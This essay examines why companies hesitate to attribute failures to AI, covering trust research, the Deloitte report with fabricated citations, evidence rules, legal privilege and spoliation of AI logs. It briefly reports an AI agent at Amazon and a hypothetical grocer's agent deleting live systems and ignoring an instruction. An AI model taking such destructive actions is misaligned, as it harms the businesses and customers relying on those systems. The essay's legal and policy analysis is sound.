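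Longoni and colleagues argue that the effect occurs because people think algorithms are all alike. The effect vanished when they told participants that different states' algorithms had very little in common, and also when a person would make the final decision in the second state. A company that names AI might therefore limit the damage by explaining how its other systems differ and who checks them.

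These results matter most to companies that sell AI. If an airline's chatbot fails and its customers start to distrust chatbots, that distrust mostly hurts other companies. It would hurt the airline more if the airline had built the chatbot and sold it to others. This is an inference, since Longoni and colleagues asked about other public agencies, not about other products from the same seller. But it fits Amazon's motive in the Kiro case.

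The type of mistake probably matters as well. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes lab experiments in which people inferred too much from AI failures on tasks that humans find easy. An agent that deletes a live system, which a trainee would know not to do, may harm a product's reputation more than a subtle bug that does customers just as much damage.

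### Trust lost by admitting to AI use

When a company names AI as a factor in a failure, it also reveals that it was using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarizes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 5,000 participants, on how disclosing AI use by itself affects trust. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Saying that a human had reviewed the output, or that AI had only done the proofreading, didn't prevent the drop. Trust fell further if somebody else revealed the AI use.

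That last result supports the assumption that C is larger than D, but the difference may be too small to make candour the better choice. Suppose that a company's losses are proportional to the trust it loses, and that disclosure reduces trust in it by 16% to 20%. Even if exposure destroyed all trust in the company, the loss would be only five or six times the loss from disclosure. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, it would have to be more than ten times as large for candour to be better. Judged on lost trust alone, silence would therefore be the better choice unless q were above 0.16 to 0.2.

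Later studies mostly find a penalty too, though its size varies. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse whose director had just dismissed a colleague by letter. Those who learned that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT trusted him 0.46 standard deviations less. A second experiment with the same design showed a similar pattern. But the sample is small, and people particularly want a human to write a dismissal letter.

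Other researchers have found smaller or less consistent effects. *The authenticity penalty*, a magazine summary, describes 16 preregistered experiments that researchers at Wharton, the University of Michigan and NYU Stern ran with 27,491 participants. People rated creative writing 6.2% lower on average (0.24 standard deviations) when they believed AI was involved, and the effect didn't fade over the period of the studies. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews the evidence and lists similar penalties in news, but both positive and negative effects in advertising. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) varied how much detail news articles gave about their use of AI and concluded that not every disclosure lowers trust, though they had only 40 participants. Wording also seems to matter. In Florida State University's *New Research on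 the Effects of AI Disclosure on Perception of News*, readers found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted".

None of these follow-ups concerns a failure, so they show only part of what a company would lose by naming AI in a postmortem: the loss from revealing that it uses AI. That loss should be largest for firms whose clients think they are paying for human work, such as consultancies and design studios, and small for AWS, whose customers already know that it builds and uses AI. The figures also all come from questionnaires or small choices in experiments, so a 16% fall in a trust score may not mean a 16% fall in sales.

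### Blaming the AI

A firm that bought its AI from a supplier may gain by naming it, because the fault then seems to be the supplier's and the firm's own staff and managers look like victims of a bad product. Such a gain makes D negative in the model. Air Canada tried something similar after its website chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about refunds in 2022. A Canadian tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

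Some people do accept such arguments. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a user told it to make money. Participants judged the AI more harshly than the user on every measure, including blame. They even thought the AI was better able to foresee the outcome (67.9 against 38.1, a difference of 0.69 standard deviations). But the user's instruction was fairly innocent, and participants might be less forgiving of an engineer who ran a risky command without reading it.

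Other evidence suggests that blaming the AI often fails as an excuse. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) considered scenarios in which an AI behaved badly, and in every scenario some of them also blamed the user. Many asked why the user hadn't shut the system down. People who knew more about AI often pointed to bad prompts, and others blamed the programmers. Engineers may therefore be less sympathetic than the general public to an employee who blames the AI.

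*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines whom people blame when they can't blame the AI. Mock jurors divided the fault for a leaked manuscript, and three of them gave identical answers: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI itself. They then had to divide the fault again without the AI as an option. If the company were responsible for its AI as employers generally are for their employees, its share would rise to 55%. The study calls any shortfall "blame leakage", because part of the AI's share has gone to the user or the victim instead. When the AI is an option, 15% of the fault is assigned to something that can't pay compensation or change how it is managed.

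Blaming AI may protect an engineer whose employer told her to use the tool, but it is less useful to the executive who chose it, because people will next ask who approved the purchase. It can also hide the same management failures that "human error" hides, such as a rushed rollout or a lack of training.

When one firm develops an AI system and another deploys it, each has a motive to blame the other. The developer tends to say that the customer set the system up badly, and the customer tends to say that the system misbehaved, so an outsider can compare the two accounts. When one company both builds and uses the AI, as Amazon does with Kiro, no second firm has an interest in naming the AI as a cause. A competing account then has to come from employees, usually anonymously, as it did in Amazon's case.

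### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by the consultancy Deloitte Australia, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The review examined the rules and computer system that the department used to penalize jobseekers who missed their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that didn't exist and quoted words a judge had never written. The Australian Financial Review reported the errors in August.

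In early October the department posted a corrected version. Unlike the first version, it disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The corrected report didn't say that AI had caused the errors, so Deloitte disclosed AI involvement without making an AI attribution. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations hadn't changed, and Deloitte said it had resolved the matter with its client.

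Deloitte seems to have stayed silent until someone caught it, but more innocent explanations are possible. Its staff may not have thought the tool worth mentioning, or some may not have told their managers how they had used it. According to the disclosure, the department held the licence for the tool, so its officials may have known that Deloitte's team had access to AI.

Deloitte did have reasons to say nothing, because it sells human expertise, the kind of work for which Schilke and Reimann found a trust penalty, and advises clients on adopting AI. But its chance of exposure was much higher than the 0.1 in the example. The report was public, and anyone with a library catalogue could check whether a cited book existed, whereas the evidence for what Kiro did in December 2025 is in Amazon's private logs. If the risk of exposure encourages candour, it should encourage more of it about published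 documents than about software failures.

Cases like Deloitte's would give a misleading estimate of q. They are public because someone found the errors, so a count of them would miss any consultant whose AI-written footnotes happened to be correct.

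## Why legal risk discourages candid findings

A company can avoid bad press by keeping a postmortem internal, but it may still have to give the document to someone who sues. Because the document could help the plaintiff, the prospect of a lawsuit can discourage engineers from writing candidly even for their own team.

### From an engineer's draft to a plaintiff's exhibit

Suppose the grocer uses an AI system to write its product descriptions. It leaves the nut warning off a cake's description, and a customer with an allergy ends up in hospital. The investigating engineer drafts three sentences: "The AI left out the warning. Support staff had reported two similar omissions in May. We discussed checking descriptions against suppliers' ingredient lists but put it off."

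The customer sues. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, his lawyers ask for everything the grocer wrote about the missing warning. US courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, including those its employees made as part of their work, so the jury may well see the draft.

The draft shows that the grocer knew of the danger in May and chose to wait, although a precaution was available. Without it, the customer's lawyers would have to piece this together from support tickets and testimony. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, likewise argues that an AI developer's account of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew can help prevent the next incident, but can also help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor.

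Naming the AI also helps the customer under product liability law, which requires the makers and sellers of a defective product to pay for the harm it causes. The plaintiff must show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm, but some of these claims don't require proof that anyone was careless. Whereas "An employee forgot the warning" describes one person's lapse, "The AI left out the warning" points to a product, a possible defect and a link to the injury. It also suggests that the same system may have endangered other people, who could sue too.

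Whether software counts as a product is still contested, but McGregor thinks US courts are moving toward treating it as one. He cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, the about two thousand similar lawsuits pending at the time, and a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI. The risk is probably smaller for failures like Amazon's outages, since product liability law mostly covers injuries and damaged property, not lost sales.

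Deleting the sentence about the AI might not protect the grocer for long. *Prompts and Production* (2026), a guide from the law firm Spencer Fane, warns companies that courts treat prompts, AI outputs and usage logs as ordinary evidence, which the other side can demand if it is relevant. Companies must also keep such evidence once they expect a lawsuit. The customer's lawyers could find the faulty description in the logs, though they would have to know to ask for them and might need an expert to interpret them. The grocer's other engineers, who read the postmortem but not the logs, might never learn that the AI was involved.

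### Why Rule 407 protects the repair but not the analysis

US law is meant to avoid punishing companies for making things safer after an accident. Under the federal evidence rule, *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, a plaintiff can't use a later safety measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. If the grocer starts checking descriptions against ingredient lists, the customer can't use this to prove that it should have done so earlier. He can still use it for other purposes, such as contradicting a manager who testifies that such a check was impossible.

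The rule covers more than repairs. An evidence treatise, in *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, lists new safety devices, company rules, warnings, product designs and the dismissal of an employee, but says courts generally don't count reviews or studies made after an accident. In *Ponds et al v. Force Corporation*, a federal court followed an earlier appeals court decision and found that the rule did not bar most of a "Root Cause Investigation Report". This fits the rule's wording, which covers measures that would have made the earlier harm less likely, such as an ingredient check, but not an explanation of why there was no check.

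Some states are more protective. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts notes that its courts have extended the exclusion to the results of a defendant's investigation into an accident's causes. But such rules only limit what a jury sees. The customer's lawyers could still obtain the engineer's analysis in discovery and use it to decide whom to question.

Rule 407 also doesn't cover repairs by someone who isn't being sued, as the court noted in *Ponds*. If the developer retrains the AI system after the accident, a customer who sues only the grocer may be able to use the retraining as evidence. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) points out that the rule doesn't clearly protect recommendations that nobody carried out, either. If an engineer proposes nine improvements and her company makes only three, a future plaintiff may be able to use the other six as evidence.

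Companies have a legal reason to make repairs even without the rule. The same treatise, in *§ 13.02 Rationale*, suggests that a lawyer would tell the owner of something dangerous to fix it after a first accident, because a plaintiff in a later case could use that accident to prove the owner knew of the danger. A lawyer has no comparable reason to tell the owner to write down what went wrong.

### How companies use privilege

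Companies can try to keep an investigation out of discovery by having a lawyer commission it, so that legal privilege protects it. In the US, privilege has two main forms. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with consultants the lawyer needs to give that advice. Work-product protection covers documents prepared because someone reasonably expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so the customer's lawyers could still ask the engineer under oath what the AI did.

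When deciding whether work-product protection covers a document, courts often ask whether the company would have produced much the same document without the prospect of a lawsuit. A routine postmortem usually isn't protected, because the company would have written it anyway. Google's guidance, for example, calls for a postmortem after any data loss, whether or not anyone might sue. Writing postmortems consistently makes it harder for a company to argue that it wrote a particular one for its lawyers.

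Most of the evidence on how legal risk discourages candid findings comes from data breach investigations, which lawyers often run. Three US rulings made companies less confident that their reports would stay private.

**Capital One (2020).** In 2019 a hacker stole the data of about 100 million Capital One customers. The day after it discovered the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate under the firm's direction. Mandiant's report gave a timeline, explained which defences had failed and recommended repairs. A court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank had failed to show that the report would have been substantially different without a lawsuit. Capital One had a contract with Mandiant before the breach, and the report had gone to the board and dozens of technical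 employees.

Clark Hill, a law firm that had been hacked, lost a similar dispute in 2021, even though its outside lawyers had directed the consultant (Alston & Bird, 2021). The firm said that a separate security company had handled the ordinary business investigation. According to Law360's *Privilege Lessons From Clark Hill Cybersecurity Doc Ruling*, the court found that the consultant had simply replaced that company, which never finished its investigation. Clark Hill had also shared the consultant's report with its leadership, its IT staff and the FBI.

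In the 2021 Rutter's case, the convenience-store chain's contract with its investigators suggested that its lawyers didn't yet know whether a breach had occurred, so the court doubted that the lawyers were preparing for a lawsuit. The investigators had also worked alongside the chain's IT staff and sent their report directly to the chain.

Courts sometimes protect a company's report from disclosure, as one did for the hotel group Marriott in 2021 even though the report contained security recommendations. Legal 500's *Data Protection and Cybersecurity* notes that several other rulings still support protection. But the courts' reasons for denying it encourage practices that make it harder to learn from a failure. A company strengthens its claim by keeping the report from its technical staff, leaving out recommendations and hiring investigators who have never seen its systems. Debevoise, the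 firm that lost the Capital One dispute, calls the last of these a "Catch-22" in *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), since good security practice is to hire investigators before anything goes wrong.

### What engineers stop receiving

Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with breaches. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer estimated that 75% of cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% now produced none. An investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

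When lawyers did allow a report, they usually helped write it. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled two or three days of argument over whether he could call a particular server vulnerable. Several lawyers were more willing to allow a full report if the company's security had been good, so the worst failures were the least likely to get one.

The company's own engineers may then receive only a spoken summary, sometimes passed on by a lawyer who misunderstood it. One investigator gave the example of a client that might need to block 7,000 internet addresses, too many to read out over the phone. Months later, the engineers can't check whether they have made the recommended repairs, and new staff can't read about them. An IT manager also can't show the board an outside expert's recommendation when asking for money. During some investigations,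 the employees who knew the systems best had to leave calls once they had answered the lawyers' questions.

Some lawyers defended these practices, saying that spoken advice was usually enough, that many written recommendations were boilerplate meant to sell more services, and that early guesses could be wrong. In one case, a chief executive concluded that hackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the attack had begun before they reached it. If a hasty memo had blamed that computer, a plaintiff could have used it despite the mistake.

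Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't show how common a practice is or prove what caused it. Investigators also have a commercial interest in writing reports, and breach lawyers have one in stressing confidentiality. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, so Schwarcz and colleagues think lawyers often overestimate the benefit of secrecy, although Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* reports a dramatic rise in such lawsuits since 2020. Most interviewees thought companies still tested their security before a breach, even though privilege rarely covers those tests. So legal risk doesn't stop all candid writing, perhaps because the tests are useful enough to justify the risk.

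Extending this pattern to AI failures is an inference. Lawyers may be even more cautious when a company's own AI injures someone, because the company can't present itself as the victim of a crime, as it could after a breach. But many AI failures are small, and engineers will probably write them up before a lawyer hears of them.

### Turning incidents into engineering requirements

McGregor argued in June 2026 that the companies best able to explain AI failures are the most reluctant to document them because they fear lawsuits. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their in-house lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. He is working with an organization called Arcadia Impact on how to do this.

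For the grocer, the result might be a single instruction: "Check every generated description against the supplier's ingredient list before publishing it." It would not mention the customer in hospital or the complaints in May. Replacing the analysis with this instruction also helps the grocer under Rule 407, which usually doesn't cover an analysis but does cover a safety measure once the grocer adopts it.

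The protection is incomplete. If the grocer never builds the check and a second customer falls ill, Rule 407 won't apply, because the instruction came before that injury. The instruction's date will also help to show when the grocer knew. Privilege may not help either, since courts in the breach cases often treated advice on preventing a repeat as a business service. The safety of McGregor's approach would therefore depend largely on how little the lawyers wrote down.

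Engineers at the grocer would be told what to build without learning the reason. The product description team could follow the instruction, but a team using the same AI to write recipe cards might not realize that it omits allergens. Years later, someone trying to speed up the website might remove a slow check whose purpose nobody remembers. The lawyers could reduce these risks by letting engineers read the incident file, but the more people who read it, the weaker any claim of privilege becomes.

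Outsiders would learn nothing, so the developer wouldn't know that its system drops allergen warnings, and other shops might make the same mistake. If the grocer would otherwise have published a full account, McGregor's advice deprives the public of it. If the grocer's lawyers would otherwise have stopped the engineer from writing anything, the advice helps the company learn and outsiders lose nothing. The breach interviews suggest that lawyers often do stop such writing. Still, a company that becomes good at fixing problems privately may see less reason to share what it knows. McGregor doesn't want that, and he ends by calling on companies to contribute to shared incident records.

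### Whether good reporting can lower legal risk

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, thinks that a well-designed reporting system would reduce legal risk. She told Bloomberg Government (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025) that companies in court must show they acted reasonably, and that a company has evidence of this if it reported incidents, learned from others and made improvements. A lawyer in the breach study similarly said that a judge could see the absence of any report as an attempt to hide information.

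Her argument is strongest for negligence claims, where the question is whether the company took reasonable care, and weaker where a plaintiff only has to prove a defect. It also depends on the company making the repairs. Lawsuits tend to arise from faults a company didn't fix, so a court may weigh its record of careful repairs against one document about the fault that hurt the plaintiff.

Reporting can also prevent lawsuits by preventing injuries. Suppose the grocer's AI has 20 faults, and each unrepaired fault has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million lawsuit. Without written reviews, engineers repair 12 faults, and the other eight have an expected cost of 8 × 0.1 × $1 million = $800,000. With written reviews, they repair 18, and the expected cost falls to $200,000, assuming candid documents don't make lawsuits more expensive. The reviews therefore save money unless they make each lawsuit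 more than four times as costly. But if the reviews led to only two extra repairs instead of six, they would lose money if they raised the cost of each lawsuit by more than a third. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that Jeanmarie and the cautious lawyers may disagree mainly about how much a written record improves repairs.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping reporting requirements could burden companies, backfire and yield little useful information, and that reporting could expose companies to lawsuits. The breach study supports part of this worry. If companies respond to legal risk by investigating less, a law that makes them share their findings will produce reports with little useful information. Thierer would prefer reporting to focus narrowly on critical incidents. Jeanmarie would also limit compulsory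 reports to high-consequence events and keep the reporting of near misses voluntary.

### Regulators can demand the records too

A company may also have to hand over incident records even if nobody has sued it. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands ran to 50 pages for each company and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On October 26, the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

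A demand for documents is not a finding that a company broke the law. Anthropic had warned in the filing for its planned share offering that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. It said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so its lawyers can compare a company's incident records with its advertising. If the grocer had advertised its descriptions as "checked for allergens", the engineer's draft would be evidence of deception, even if no customer had fallen ill. The agency's demands can also affect private lawsuits, because courts disagree about whether a company that gives a privileged report to a regulator can still withhold it from plaintiffs.

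A private plaintiff usually has to know about a failure before asking for documents about it, while a regulator can ask for records of every incident of a certain kind. Companies that expect a regulator's request have more reason to disclose incidents they have already recorded, since these may come out anyway, but also more reason not to record new ones.

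## Destroyed and missing evidence: spoliation law and AI logs

A plaintiff or regulator can only obtain a record that still exists. Companies eventually delete much of their data, often for good reasons such as storage costs and customers' privacy, and AI logs may last only a few weeks. Spoliation means destroying evidence, or failing to keep it, despite a duty to preserve it. US courts can punish it, but the duty usually begins only when a lawsuit is reasonably expected. By then, a company may already have lawfully deleted the records that show what its AI did.

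### Which records show what the AI did

Take the grocer's AI agent again, which had permission to delete unused files and deleted the live price list. Six kinds of record would help to establish what happened:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Whether the engineer asked for a general clean-up or named that folder |
| Outputs | What the agent wrote back, including any plan or warning |
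| Tool calls (commands an agent sends to other software) | Whether the agent or a person issued the deletion, and when |
| Model version | Which model and settings to use when repeating the task |
| Permissions | What the agent's account could delete, and who gave it that power |
| Approvals | Whether anybody agreed to the deletion, and what they saw first |

The AI's supplier might hold the prompts and outputs, while the permissions are in the grocer's own systems. Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a law firm's guide, advises companies to preserve prompts, outputs, their logs and metadata, and any document that evaluates them. It doesn't mention permissions or approvals, which could matter most in a dispute like the one over Amazon's Cost Explorer outage.

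Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, warns that many AI platforms delete data within 30 days by default. In its view, a court may also treat records on a supplier's servers as under the customer's control if the customer has a contractual right to export them. A company could then be responsible for the loss of logs it never held.

### How Rule 37(e) works

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence in US federal courts, while state courts have their own rules. EDRM, an organization for electronic-discovery professionals, reprints Rule 37(e) in *Rule 37*, with the notes of the committee that rewrote it in 2015.

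A judge has to decide whether the company had a duty to keep the record when it was lost. The rule doesn't create that duty, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015). It relies on older case law, which requires a company to keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. According to Kilpatrick, the duty can begin with notice of a lawsuit, a subpoena, a formal investigation, or knowledge of a possible claim. The company should then issue a litigation hold, an instruction to keep everything relevant and switch off automatic deletion. The committee warns judges against hindsight, because early events often give only limited information about a later lawsuit.

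If the duty existed, the company had to take reasonable steps to meet it. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the company's resources and its experience of litigation, and the committee doesn't expect perfection. A company that took sensible precautions isn't at fault if a flood destroys its servers. Routine deletion in good faith also counts in a company's favour, but the company may have to suspend the deletion once it expects a lawsuit.

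Even a careless loss has no further consequences under the rule if the company can restore the record or the other side can get the information elsewhere. If neither is possible and the loss harms the other side's case ("prejudice"), the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". For example, if the grocer has lost its agent's log and wants an engineer to testify that the log looked normal, the judge could exclude that testimony, because the log might have contradicted it, or let both sides tell the jury about the loss.

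An adverse inference goes further by letting a court or jury assume that lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Under Rule 37(e), a judge can allow one only after a finding that the party meant to keep its opponent from using the information in the lawsuit. With that finding, the judge can also dismiss the case or rule against the party. Gross negligence isn't enough, although some federal courts accepted even ordinary negligence before 2015.

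The committee reasoned that an accidental loss is not evidence of what the lost material contained. An automatic timer deletes helpful and harmful logs at the same rate, so a jury that assumes a missing log was harmful could give the plaintiff a better case than the log would have. Someone who deliberately destroys a log, however, probably knows or fears what it contains.

This reasoning about probability is sound, but it can be hard on the plaintiff. She has lost evidence through no fault of her own, and the best proof of intent may be in internal messages that the company also controls. The committee left judges free to decide which side must prove prejudice, partly because it can be unfair to ask someone to prove the importance of a document she has never seen.

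### An outage, a deletion and a claim letter

On day 0 the grocer's agent deletes the price list, and a caterer's $30,000 order for a wedding never goes through. The agent's log is set to delete itself on day 30. On day 45 the caterer's lawyer writes to claim her losses. Whether a court can punish the grocer for the missing log depends mainly on what happened before day 30:

| Before the deletion on day 30 | Was there a duty to keep the log? | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
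|---|---|---|
| Nothing suggested that anyone would sue | No | No penalty |
| The caterer threatened to sue on day 10. Staff forgot about the timer, but a backup survives | Yes | The grocer hands over the backup, and no penalty follows |
| As above, but no copy survives and the log mattered to her case | Yes | Measures to make up for the loss, but no adverse inference |
| As above, but a manager let the timer run so that she couldn't get the log | Yes | The jury may assume that the log would have hurt the grocer |

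The first row is less certain than it looks. If support staff knew on day 2 that a wedding order had failed, the caterer could argue that any sensible company would have expected a lawsuit. The grocer could reply that an outage ruins thousands of orders and hardly anybody sues. That reply would be weaker if the grocer had also claimed work-product protection for a review it wrote on day 5, since the protection depends on having expected a lawsuit.

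An engineer might also read the log on day 3, see that the agent had ignored an instruction, and do nothing to save the log. If the grocer had no reason to expect a claim, Rule 37(e) doesn't apply. But the worse the log looked, the harder it would be for the grocer to argue later that it hadn't expected one.

The letter still protects whatever remains. If logs are automatically deleted after 30 days, records from day 15 onwards still exist on day 45, and they might show the agent repeating its mistake or someone narrowing its permissions. If the grocer lets the deletion continue, it loses another day of these records every day, and a court can now hold it responsible for the loss.

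### OpenAI's output logs

A court can also make the duty explicit by ordering a company to keep its logs. The best-known order of this kind came in copyright litigation against OpenAI. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and other news publishers also sued. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which could show how often it reproduced their articles.

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without an order. On May 13 Wang therefore ordered it to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require deletion (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*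 (2025) reports that a district judge left the order in place in June.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), agreed by both sides, ended OpenAI's broad duty to preserve logs on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. The agreement did not change either side's obligations under Rule 37(e).

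The order covered only future deletions, so the publishers need other grounds to seek a penalty for earlier ones. In a motion filed on July 9, 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and of continuing to delete logs after Wang's order. They asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on a sample of 20 million logs and to tell the jury about the deletions. They based the first request partly on the prejudice provision of Rule 37(e) and said the intent provision would support all their requests.

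These are allegations. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterized events and were complaining about routine practice in heavily contested cases (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). It has also said it limits log sharing to protect users' privacy (San Mateo Daily Journal, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). In early November 2026, the publishers were still waiting to learn whether the judge would decide the case without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

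Someone harmed by an AI failure could ask for a similar preservation order, but normally only after suing, which in the caterer's case would be at least two weeks too late.

### The New York Times's lost ChatExplorer logs

In the same litigation, OpenAI and Microsoft accused the Times of losing its own logs from ChatExplorer, the newspaper's internal tool for using OpenAI's models. The Times's lawyers had ordered staff to keep the logs, but the employee responsible thought the system already kept them for a year. According to Kilpatrick, it kept them for only 90 days. When the Times discovered the mistake, it moved the logs to a system that kept them for 360 days and began making a second copy to keep for ten years.

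OpenAI and Microsoft asked for all the logs and for four hours of testimony about how the Times had tried to preserve them. The court refused both requests in 2025. It held that the logs weren't relevant to the case, so their accidental loss didn't raise an issue under Rule 37(e). It cited an earlier ruling that a party seeking a penalty must show that the lost information would have actively supported its claim.

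That requirement could be a serious obstacle in a case about an AI failure. The caterer would have to show from other evidence that the agent's log would have helped her, perhaps with a server record that traced the deletion to the agent's account. If the grocer had lost that record too, she might have no way to show this. But AI logs can still be relevant in other cases under the ruling. What the Times's staff typed into a chatbot had little to do with whether OpenAI had copied the newspaper's articles, whereas the commands an agent issued during an outage would be central to a dispute about the outage.

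### Tesla's missing crash data

On April 25, 2019, a Tesla drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour. The driver said he was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and had looked away to find a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Moments later, the car sent Tesla's servers a "collision snapshot", a record of what its cameras had detected, and marked its own copy for deletion.

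Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, describe how the victims' lawyers tried for years to get the snapshot, which Tesla told them it didn't have. In 2024, while preparing to go to trial without it, the lawyers recovered the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known for extracting data from wrecked Teslas. Within minutes, he found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot just after the crash.

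The data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path through the spot where the couple stood. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers 170 feet in under two seconds. The victims' lawyers argued that the car had failed to warn the driver. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the data was "amazingly helpful" to the company because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

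Tesla said it had been "clumsy" but had hidden nothing, and that it had thought it didn't have the snapshot until it found it. Tesla also said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. That is hard to reconcile with the testimony of a manager on the Autopilot team, who said somebody at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database.

Judge Beth Bloom didn't find sufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but she made the company pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it. This fits the logic of Rule 37(e), since the plaintiffs eventually got the data and the judge hadn't found intent.

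In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks the award down into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly. Tesla called the dispute an "irrelevant issue" when it asked for a new trial. Nobody can isolate the dispute's effect, because the jury also had to judge Autopilot's design and whether Tesla should have let it run on that kind of road. If the missing data did contribute, it cost Tesla far more through the jury's opinion of the company than through any formal penalty.

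Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants the verdict overturned, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The attorneys general of those three states have asked the court to throw out the judgment or cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory award (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The cap would be about $128 million, based on the $42.6 million Tesla owes in compensation.

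### A lawyer who deleted his ChatGPT account

Intent is much easier to prove when someone deletes a log just after a judge has asked for it. In *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, a lawyer filed a brief with four quotations that didn't appear in the cases he cited. He denied that AI had written any of it, but admitted to using ChatGPT for "a general search". On April 20, 2026, the court ordered him to produce his ChatGPT history for the case. He deleted the account on April 23 and got a $5.27 refund for the unused week. He then told the court that his account "has been deleted" and that he had tried in good faith to recover it.

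Emails from OpenAI revealed the dates and showed that the lawyer had bought a paid subscription four days before filing the brief. The court found that he had destroyed the history in bad faith, so it drew an adverse inference that the history would have shown ChatGPT generated the false quotations. It doubted that Rule 37(e) applied, because he had deprived the court, rather than an opposing party, of evidence, but said the result would be the same either way.

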